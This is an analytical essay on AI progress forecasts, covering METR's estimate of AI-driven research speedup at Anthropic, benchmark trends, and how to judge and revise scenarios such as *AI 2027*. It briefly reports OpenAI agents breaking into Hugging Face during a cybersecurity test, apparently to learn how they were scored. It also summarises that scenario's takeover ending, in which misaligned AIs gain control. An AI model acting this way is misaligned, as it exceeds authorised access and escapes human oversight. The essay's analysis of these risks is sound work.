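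The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. These estimates were so uncertain that "less than two" was a much firmer claim than the evidence supported.

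#### The missing evidence

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster too.

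That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves forecasters with an expert opinion instead of a result they can reproduce. Zvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. It may, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed about parts of it. The full report therefore might not narrow the range.

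### The industry-wide trend

Epoch AI's index of the whole industry has been steadier. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster around April 2024, reaching roughly 15 points a year. This change in slope lasted. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, so there was no clear second acceleration while Anthropic's own scores were rising sharply.

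Short stretches of this index are easy to misread. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, which is about 15 points a year. Starting from the 154 that Cotra used at the beginning of 2026 gives about 18 points a year, which a reader could mistake for a new trend.

Anthropic's progress can speed up without the industry's record rising faster. Suppose the record rises by 15 points a year, and in one year Anthropic goes from four points behind it to two points ahead. Anthropic has gained 21 points, 1.4 times the industry's rate, but four of the six extra points came from catching up. The public index also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased systems, which had a large effect on METR's estimate.

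An industry's growth can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue each year, and another earns $10 million and grows tenfold each year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. This kind of acceleration ends when the faster-growing company makes up nearly all of the total.

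If Anthropic's models are gaining about 29 points a year and the company keeps releasing them, they can't stay close to a record that rises by only 15 points a year. The public index should then rise clearly above its old trend during 2027. If it doesn't, the acceleration was probably temporary, or limited to the tests and models that Anthropic uses internally.

### Time horizons above 16 hours

METR's time horizon could not provide a second check on Mythos Preview because the model had reached the top of the scale. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours and warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

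To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the tested lengths, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve. Suppose the longest tasks are ten that take a person 16 hours each, and the odds of success fall by about 45% with each doubling of length. The estimated horizon is 43 hours if the model completes seven of the ten, 79 hours if it completes eight, and just over 200 if it completes nine. One lucky result can therefore more than double the estimate, and a doubling represents about four months of progress at the recent rate.

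Other ways of getting a figure are no more reliable. Forecasting AI Futures converted the jump in Anthropic's index into time-horizon doublings, applied them to Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, and got 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That calculation used the steep ratio of 4.28. With the chart readings, the same method would give about 50 hours. Both figures are above METR's lower limit of 16 hours, so that limit can't show which estimate of the jump was better.

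The obvious remedy is a longer set of tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues used for METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work requiring judgement. For example, METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks cover less tidy work, but the published series begins in March 2026, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

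Judgement is also where a change of pace would be hardest to detect. Newsroom America reports that, on the test-design tasks, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and has rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Those two ratings show improvement, but a forecaster would need at least a third, from a different date, to judge whether it was speeding up.

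## Deciding whether a scenario is obsolete

A change in the trend can bring a scenario's dates closer without making the rest of it more likely. When critics said in November 2025 that *AI 2027* had been postponed, and when its authors said a year later that 2027 looked likely after all, both were talking about timing. But a scenario can also become obsolete because its causes don't work as described, or because somebody publishes a more useful forecast.

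### Three meanings of "obsolete"

A scenario is obsolete in the most serious sense when events refute a core premise, one that its later events depend on. This can happen even to a forecast with accurate dates. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He had assumed that the amount of oil drillers could recover was roughly fixed. Hydraulic fracturing refuted that premise by letting them extract oil from rock that had been useless to them. In 2018 production passed the 1970 peak, and the forecast could no longer justify planning for permanent decline.

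A scenario's dates are superseded when its authors expect the events at a different time, but its premises may still hold. For most of the period between mid-2025 and November 2026, *AI 2027*'s main authors expected coding to be automated later than in their story, but they still thought that this would lead quickly to superintelligence.

A forecast can also become obsolete without being wrong, because a better one has come out. Monday's forecast of rain on Saturday may be right, but someone planning a Saturday wedding should use Thursday's forecast once it is available. Which forecast is better depends on how it will be used. A company that wants to know when its security has to be ready should use the latest dates. If it wants to rehearse its response to a theft of model weights, the 2025 story may be more useful, because a rehearsal needs a sequence of events and the later updates are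 mostly estimates.

People often prove one of these claims and then assert another. For example, when an author changes a forecast date or returns to the old one, that doesn't show whether a premise is true.

### Finding the core premises

A grader can find a scenario's core premises by removing each claim in turn and checking whether the ending still follows. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Lifland told AXRP that the outcome was overdetermined once people had handed everything over to AIs with the wrong goals, so the choice of weapon is not a core premise.

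China's theft of the model weights is harder to classify. In the story, it keeps China only a few months behind, and that pressure helps persuade the committee to continue. Another close competitor could have the same effect, and in 2025 the leading company's real rivals were closer behind it than the scenario predicted. The core premise is therefore that a competitor is close behind, and the theft is one way for that to happen. If the theft never happens, the grader should still count it as a miss. Otherwise a defender can replace each failed event with a vaguer one until no evidence could count against the story.

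A premise should be just specific enough for the next event to follow from it. "AI keeps improving" is too weak to produce superintelligence within a year of automated coding. Five premises seem to be enough for the race ending:

| Core premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | AI does most of the work at leading companies, but progress is no faster than before |
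| The speedup feeds on itself, leading from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | Companies automate coding, and years of ordinary progress follow |
| The AIs acquire goals that their developers did not intend and cannot correct in time | Reliable tests show that systems this capable have the intended goals |
| A close rival makes it costly to stop | The leader is years ahead, or the rivals agree to a pause that each can check |
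| The people in charge continue anyway and hand over control | They stop, or keep control |

The slowdown ending shares the first two premises but not the last. If governments stopped the race in time, they would make the race ending obsolete without refuting the scenario's claims about how AI speeds up research.

A capability jump such as Mythos Preview is mostly evidence about the first premise. It is weak evidence about the second, because a one-time gain doesn't show that progress will speed up further progress, and it provides almost no evidence about the last two.

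### How far one jump should move a forecast

How strongly a jump counts for or against a scenario depends on how probable the jump would be if the scenario were right, compared with how probable it would be if a rival account were right.

Suppose a forecaster gives a fast-progress scenario a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance. A new model then makes a jump that had a 40% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress. In 100 such situations, the jump would occur in eight of the 20 with fast progress and eight of the 80 with slow progress. The forecaster should therefore now give the fast-progress scenario a 50% chance. Chances of 60% and 15% for the jump would have led to the same result, because only their four-to-one ratio matters.

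The next few models return to the old trend. Suppose such a return after a jump like this one has a 30% chance under fast progress and an 80% chance under slow progress. The scenario's probability falls to 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 27%.

| Evidence | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Probability of the scenario afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 20% |
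| The jump | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Return to trend | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

The forecaster ends up a little above 20% because the jump was stronger evidence for the scenario than the return to trend was against it.

The result also depends on describing the rival view fairly. Most people who expect slow progress allow for an occasional one-time gain. If they would have given this jump a 20% chance, it was only twice as likely under the scenario as under their view, and it should raise the scenario's probability from 20% to 33% instead of 50%.

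A single observation can decide between two accounts only if one of them made it nearly impossible. To raise the scenario from 20% to 99%, the jump would have to be about 400 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. If it had a 40% chance under fast progress, it must have had about a 0.1% chance under slow progress, and few accounts of AI are that definite. For the same reason, one quiet year can't rule out a scenario that allowed for quiet years.

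An observation can support a view whose holders thought it unlikely, if holders of rival views thought it even less likely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. If a slow-progress rival had given it 0.5%, seeing that speedup would favour the faster view by eight to one and raise its probability from, say, 20% to 67%.

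But people outside Anthropic have seen only METR's estimate of the speedup. Suppose METR would certainly report such a speedup if it were real, but would also report one 10% of the time if it were not. The report then had a 13.6% chance under the faster view and a 10.5% chance under the slower one. That ratio of only 1.3 should raise the probability of the faster view from 20% to about 25%. The error rate of such reports matters more when the claim is more surprising.

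Anthropic's redactions make that error rate hard for readers to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. A reader who trusts METR's judgement can reasonably revise their view much more than one who doesn't, even if the two agree about everything else.

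### When the date keeps moving

Authors can usually adjust a scenario after a wrong prediction, so it may survive for years without anyone refuting it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists treat their theories in much the same way, and that they are often right to do so. His 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" describes science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members won't give up and a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

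Uranus, for example, strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. Einstein explained the oddity with general relativity, which replaced the Newtonian core.

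Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already gone wrong. One of his examples was Marxism, which had predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries. After revolution came in Russia instead, Marxists explained why.

In Lakatos's terms, a scenario's main premises are its hard core, and its dates and growth rates are its protective belt. A rescheduled scenario has become unfalsifiable if its authors can't name any observation that would make them give up a premise. A warning sign is a series of new dates, each with an explanation for the last miss but no prediction that could fail before the next deadline.

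The AI Futures Project's record on this test is mostly good, and its dates have moved in both directions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after a year in which he had moved his forecasts later. But one reason for the change looks ad hoc. According to FutureSearch, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI has to be to count as an Automated Coder. A lower threshold brings the date forward even if the trend stays the same. To make the change progressive, he would have to say what else he predicts from the lower threshold, such as how many engineers a company would give up to keep an AI with a particular time horizon.

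The project's change of method that August is easier to defend. Lifland and colleagues began forecasting from coding uplift and revenue as well as time horizons. For uplift, they estimate how quickly "uplift minus 1" doubles and extend that trend to the level of an Automated Coder, subtracting 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help. Critics can check whether the doublings continue. The new method also left the project's dates almost unchanged, so the change was not an attempt to rescue a failing forecast.

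The project took a larger risk in its November summary, which lists several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. If 2028 ends without such a system and without a deliberate slowdown, the project will need a much better explanation than noisy data for postponing the date again.

One serious objection to judging forecasts this way is that decisions about AI can't wait for hindsight. Lakatos assessed scientific programmes over decades, mostly in hindsight, and he accepted that a degenerating programme might recover. Paul Feyerabend replied that if scientists may always wait a little longer, the standard never requires them to abandon a programme. Forecasters should also change their dates when the evidence changes, and a good revision may predict nothing new. If a station announces that the 9:00 train is 20 minutes late, passengers should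 expect it at 9:20. Treating every such revision as an excuse would reward forecasters for keeping outdated dates.

The objection holds for dates but not for the explanations given for them. Someone who blames a train's delay on a signal failure implies that other trains on the line should be late too. Likewise, a forecaster who moves a date because of a research bottleneck should be able to say where else that bottleneck will show up.

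Sceptical accounts need the same test. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI will spread through the economy like earlier technologies, "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" such as AI improving itself. AI improving itself is the central event of *AI 2027*, so that event could happen without counting against the theory. The exception is reasonable if the theory's defenders say beforehand what they would accept as a discontinuity, but without a definition they could use it to excuse almost any failed prediction.

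### Marcus and the postponed date

In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027, citing the fact that Kokotajlo himself had moved his forecast to later dates. Marcus added that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was", and that the United States had built its economy and its AI policy around a fantasy.

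Marcus was right that the dates had been superseded, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to around 2030. But Marcus described him as now agreeing that we "probably won't see AGI this decade", which overstates the agreement, because a median near 2030 means roughly even odds by then. That median also leaves a substantial chance of AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the move to a later median doesn't prove that an early arrival was never possible.

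Marcus originally criticized the scenario in the spring of 2025, saying that it was conceivable but that the future was vastly more likely to go some other way. This is true of every detailed scenario, including good ones, so it is no reason to think this one's premises are false. He also objected that the scenario served as marketing for AI companies, which want investors to believe AGI is close. That may be a good reason to worry about the scenario's influence, but it doesn't affect whether the scenario is accurate.

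The defenders' best reply is that the authors had already said most of this. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten presented the story as a fast scenario, so a year in which progress seemed somewhat slow was to be expected.

The reason for the postponement has also weakened. The AI Futures Project explained in December 2025 that it had moved its dates for full coding automation later in significant part because its forecasters had come to expect less help from AI before that point. METR's November 2026 estimate suggests that AI was already helping a great deal. If METR is right, the forecasters' earlier expectation was closer to the truth.

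Marcus could rightly answer that the authors' return to 2027 is only another forecast, not evidence that the date is correct. His claim about Trump's term is more useful than most criticism of the scenario because a grader can settle it when the term ends in January 2029.

Marcus has a stronger case about policy. A government that treats a fast scenario as its plan, when its authors consider it only one possibility, may make expensive mistakes. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at being misled. A government that treats a postponed scenario as refuted may also drop precautions that were worth taking at a 20% chance.

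### FutureSearch and the bottlenecks

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a slower estimate to the original project. Its forecasters studied the *AI 2027* models in early 2025, adapted them, and arrived at a median of 2032 for superhuman coders. They expected delays from research bottlenecks, companies' need to spend effort on making money, and government intervention. They were questioning whether the speedup would be strong enough to produce the events in the scenario, which bears on the second core premise.

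In April 2026 FutureSearch reported that the three obstacles still seemed real, but it moved its date one year earlier, to 2031, because so much of the story had begun to look familiar. Since a year had also passed, the expected wait fell from about seven years to about five.

Some of the parallels deserve more weight than others. In *AI 2027*, the company's AI becomes a skilled hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic's security researchers described the hacking ability of Mythos Preview in almost the same terms. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Both the event and its cause match the scenario, and this would have been less likely if AI progress were slow, so it is evidence for the scenario.

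The political parallels are much looser. The scenario has the Defense Department expand its contracts with OpenBrain in early 2026, and Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. But governments buy new technology whether it improves quickly or slowly, so the contract is almost no evidence for one account over the other. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch compares this with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. But the government in the scenario is drawing its leading company closer, while the real government was trying to cut Anthropic off.

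FutureSearch also compares Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations with OpenBrain's decision to keep a model secret. Both companies restricted access, but Anthropic announced its model and published what it could do. A reader looking for matches in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many of the details were right.

The defenders' strongest reply is that, by Zvi's account, METR found no bottleneck or steep loss of returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so FutureSearch can't check whether METR looked at the bottlenecks FutureSearch had in mind. The reply also doesn't address government intervention. A government that can blacklist a leading AI company can slow one down. FutureSearch's date allows for this, while the project's forecast for 2027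 excludes any substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Naam and the research tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research to estimate how long a task their AI agents could complete with 80% reliability. He estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine minutes for Google's. He had already raised the OpenAI estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

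He compared these times with the ones benchmark scores would predict. On METR's tasks, the 80% time horizon doubles with roughly every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an index score can be converted into an expected horizon. The expected horizon was about nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long. Naam puts the overestimate in *AI 2027* at more than a hundredfold.

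Part of the gap was expected, because METR's task lengths come from people who are skilled but new to the work. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference reduces OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to 3.3, which is less than two doublings, or about seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A defender of the scenario could accept a gap of that size and move the dates back slightly.

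A growing gap would be a bigger problem, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose these tasks took three and six hours on average, and the odds of success fall by the same proportion with each doubling of length.

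| Reliability | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | About 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is very close to Naam's figure. As he says, it barely grew in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as the benchmark trend. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. These estimates are only approximate, because they rest on two success rates for each month and the 80% horizons are well below the task lengths in the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

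Which row matters depends on how people use the agents. An AI meant to replace researchers has to be reliable because nobody will check its work, but one that only has to speed them up can fail often, as long as failures are easy to spot and each attempt takes few resources. The best reply to Naam is that the first core premise requires only a speedup. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by October the typical OpenAI researcher was getting 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from half a day. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. In a poll described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), 27 out of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with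 a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

So far, though, that extra work has had little visible effect on OpenAI's pace. The iXBT article reports that the company's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the whole industry since late 2024. Most of the growth in agent use came after May, so a yearly average could hide a recent acceleration, but the small gap counts against the view that agents have already transformed AI research.

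Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both claims could be true if Anthropic increased something else, such as its staff or the number of experiments it ran. But METR's guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which would leave only 20% for other inputs to explain.

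Naam's data are a good reason to stop using *AI 2027*'s time-horizon curve to predict when AI will be able to do research unaided. They don't refute the claim that AI is speeding up research, on which Anthropic and OpenAI now seem to provide conflicting evidence. If the amount of work OpenAI's agents do grows several-fold again by the end of 2027 and the company's index still rises by about 16 points a year, that will be strong evidence against the first core premise.

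The second premise has less support than the first. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind their latest models, although some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model. The last part of the story requires AI to supply the main ideas, even though a company can double its pace without that.

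### Capability without the politics

Even strong evidence for the capability claims would leave much of the story unsupported. Suppose a forecaster gives the technical half of *AI 2027* a 20% chance and thinks that, if it comes true, the political half has a 30% chance. The whole story then has a 6% chance. If a jump in a model's test scores raises the technical half to 50%, the whole story rises to 15%. The 30% stays the same because test scores don't show what the Chinese or American government will do.

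Most of the political events were not yet due in November 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the American government "wakes up" in early 2027, perhaps because it sees what AI could do in cyberwarfare, and begins to treat AI companies more like defence contractors. China does the same at about that time and steals the leading model. These claims are untested, though the lack of signs of a Chinese national project counts slightly against them. FutureSearch lowered its estimate of China's role after seeing little activity there for a year. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues still treat theft as a future risk. They think that if American companies train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and might be able to steal the weights too.

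American policy has so far been looser than in *AI 2027*, where by the autumn of 2027 government officials sit on the committee that decides whether OpenBrain's best system keeps running. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mother Jones points out that evaluators such as METR still get access only at the companies' discretion.

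The premise about the AIs' goals also needs separate evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated (August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*) and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident is good evidence that capable AIs can pursue a goal in ways their developers never authorised, but much weaker evidence that they will form lasting goals of their own and hide them, which the race ending requires.

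AI as Normal Technology offers a rival account of what follows a technical breakthrough. It takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could accept all of METR's figures and still hold this view, because evidence about research inside AI companies doesn't show how quickly everyone else will change what they do, which is the point in dispute.

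The parts of *AI 2027* are therefore useful for different purposes. Its account of research speeding itself up identifies what companies should measure. Its story of the theft is still a good exercise for a security team, whether or not China is planning one. Anyone who needs a date should take it from a later forecast and allow for a wide range. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the year passes without one.

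## Deciding when and how far to revise a published timeline

Anyone who publishes a date for a milestone will eventually want to change it, and readers will want to know whether the change was justified. Part of the answer is arithmetic that applies whatever the forecaster believes about AI.

### What consistency requires

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They also think there is a 10% chance that next month will bring a capability jump, which would raise their figure to 70%. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is. A month without a jump must therefore lower their forecast to about 26%, since 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 26% ≈ 30%.

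Suppose a forecaster says 30% today, would still say 30% after a quiet month, and would move to 70% after a jump. If a jump has a 10% chance of happening, their expected forecast for next month is 34%. They should either say 34% today or accept that a jump wouldn't justify moving to 70%.

Each month without a jump should lower the forecast a little, and the effect accumulates. Suppose the milestone will arrive in time only if progress is fast, and that the monthly chance of a jump is about 23% under fast progress and 4% under slow progress, the rates that produce the figures above. After six months without a jump, the forecaster should put the chance of the milestone arriving in time at 10%, and a jump in the seventh month should raise it to 38%. Someone who revises only when there is exciting news will ignore the first six months and raise the forecast to 70%.

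The passing of time can also move a median without other news. Forecaster A, from the scoring examples, gave 2027 a probability of 0.70 and 2028 a probability of 0.20. If each year's probability is spread evenly over the year, A's median is in mid-September 2027. If nothing has happened by the start of July, the median moves to mid-December. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, A has to rescale the remaining 30% to 100%, which raises the probability for 2028 to two-thirds and puts the median at the end of September 2028. A newspaper could report that A had pushed the forecast back by a year, although A had learned only that the event hadn't happened yet.

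The passage of time alone explains small delays better than large ones. In the invented forecast from April 2025, the mode was 2027, the median was mid-2029, and the probability for the rest of 2025 was only 3%. By January 2026, the passage of time should have moved that median later by about two months. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years over the same period, so he must have had other reasons for the change.

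The absence of early signs can be a reason to revise a timeline. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a forecaster who had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't come, he lowered his probability that AI research would be automated early. He also saw an argument for raising his probabilities for dates up to 2033, since a year of progress on trend is a reason to trust the trend, but he judged that argument weaker.

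Two people can both be right to revise their forecasts in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters divide their belief among fast, on-trend and slow progress. They agree that a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if progress is fast, 25% if it stays on trend and none if it is slow. They then see a year of progress close to the trend, which had an 80% chance of happening under the on-trend view and a 20% chance under each of the others.

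| | Fast / on trend / slow | Chance by end of 2027, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% / 40% / 10% | 55% | 39% |
| Second forecaster | 5% / 35% / 60% | 13% | 19% |

Both forecasters lose confidence, the first in fast progress and the second in slow progress, and their disagreement shrinks from 42 points to 20.

### Predictable revisions

If forecasters use all their information, nobody should be able to predict their next revision from their earlier ones. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus tested this on series of forecasts for the same event, such as economic growth in a particular year, and found that a revision in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Forecasters seemed to be adjusting to news slowly. Someone who can already tell that their next revision will bring the predicted date forward by six months should bring it forward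 now.

The test works best on the probability of an event by a fixed date. Medians are harder to test because they move later as time passes without the event, as A's did.

The old medians collected by the AI Futures Project allow a rough check of whether Lifland revised his forecasts far enough each time. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. It moved later twice during 2025, to 2033 and 2035, and earlier at least twice in 2026. That makes nine revisions with only two changes of direction. If a coin flip had decided each direction, there would be two or fewer changes about 14% of the time. This is weak evidence that Lifland moved too little at each step, especially since he noted his views at irregular intervals.

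By his own account, he was discounting short timelines in 2021 because he thought people who worked on AI safety were selected for believing in them. A general discount like that may well produce a series of revisions, since each new result reduces it a little more.

Errors that all fall on one side are another warning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd corrects for this by assuming that what they predict for six months ahead will take six to 18 months. The results are weak grounds for moving everyone else's dates earlier by a similar rule, because the forecasts all covered the same 18 months. One surprise could have made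 nearly all of them wrong together, and the next may go the other way.

### Moving too much

A forecaster can also overreact and then have to reverse the revision. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for this in 2021. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

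If a probability moves from p to r, uncertainty falls by p − p² − r + r². Since r must equal p on average, the average fall is the average of r² minus p², which equals the average of (r − p)². In the first example, where 30% becomes 70% or 26%, the average fall in uncertainty and the average squared change in probability are both 0.018.

Once a question is settled, no uncertainty remains, so a forecaster who starts at 30% should expect a total movement of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, over the life of the question.

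Wiblin (2026) describes swings that look too large by this standard. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, expectations of early AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025. In the second half of the year, people shifted to later dates than they had held before those models. Suppose someone's probability went from 30% to 50% to 25% that year, then rose to 60% after the news of November 2026. Their movement is 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.1225, or 0.225. That is already more than they should have expected over the whole life of the question, and they're now less certain than when they began.

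The test needs many questions, because the equality holds only on average and some consistent forecasters will happen to face unusually eventful histories. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to individual forecasters in a geopolitical tournament and found that their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell.

In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues used data from a tournament of this kind to study which revision habits went with accuracy. The data included more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 geopolitical questions, made over four years. The researchers measured separately how often people revised, by how much, and how often they confirmed their previous answer. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while the least accurate tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

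Most of this evidence is correlational, and skilled people may revise often because they follow the news more closely. But the organisers also randomly assigned some forecasters to receive training. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with the control group, and Atanasov's team found that smaller revisions accounted for part of the benefit.

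In Atanasov's data, people who made small changes did better because their first forecasts were better and left less to correct. Their success is not a reason to split a large revision into small ones. If the evidence justifies moving from 20% to 50%, going up by five points a month produces the predictable series that Nordhaus objected to.

### The AI Futures Project's dates since April 2025

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its dates often enough to illustrate these problems. Its record is easy to misread because its posts use several milestones. Besides the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), they use AGI, which the project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project also calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

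| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
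| August 2026 | SAR | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's dates of December 2030 and 2027 are for different milestones, so a reader who compares them will wrongly conclude that he moved his forecast by more than three years during 2026. For the SAR alone, he moved it by one or two years between August and November, and Lifland moved his by about three.

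Changing the milestone can also hide a revision to a forecast. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder in August 2026. The AI Futures Project called the Automated Coder a somewhat weaker milestone, and an easier milestone should arrive sooner, so he was expecting slower progress in August 2026 than in April 2025.

#### Later in 2025, earlier in April 2026

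The timelines lengthened in 2025 largely because of changes to the model. Lifland attributes his July revision to corrections in the project's timelines model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing some developers down, and his November revision to early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo also said in November that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for its April 2026 revision. First, it switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements. Second, it added results for three new models. Third, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Fourth, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

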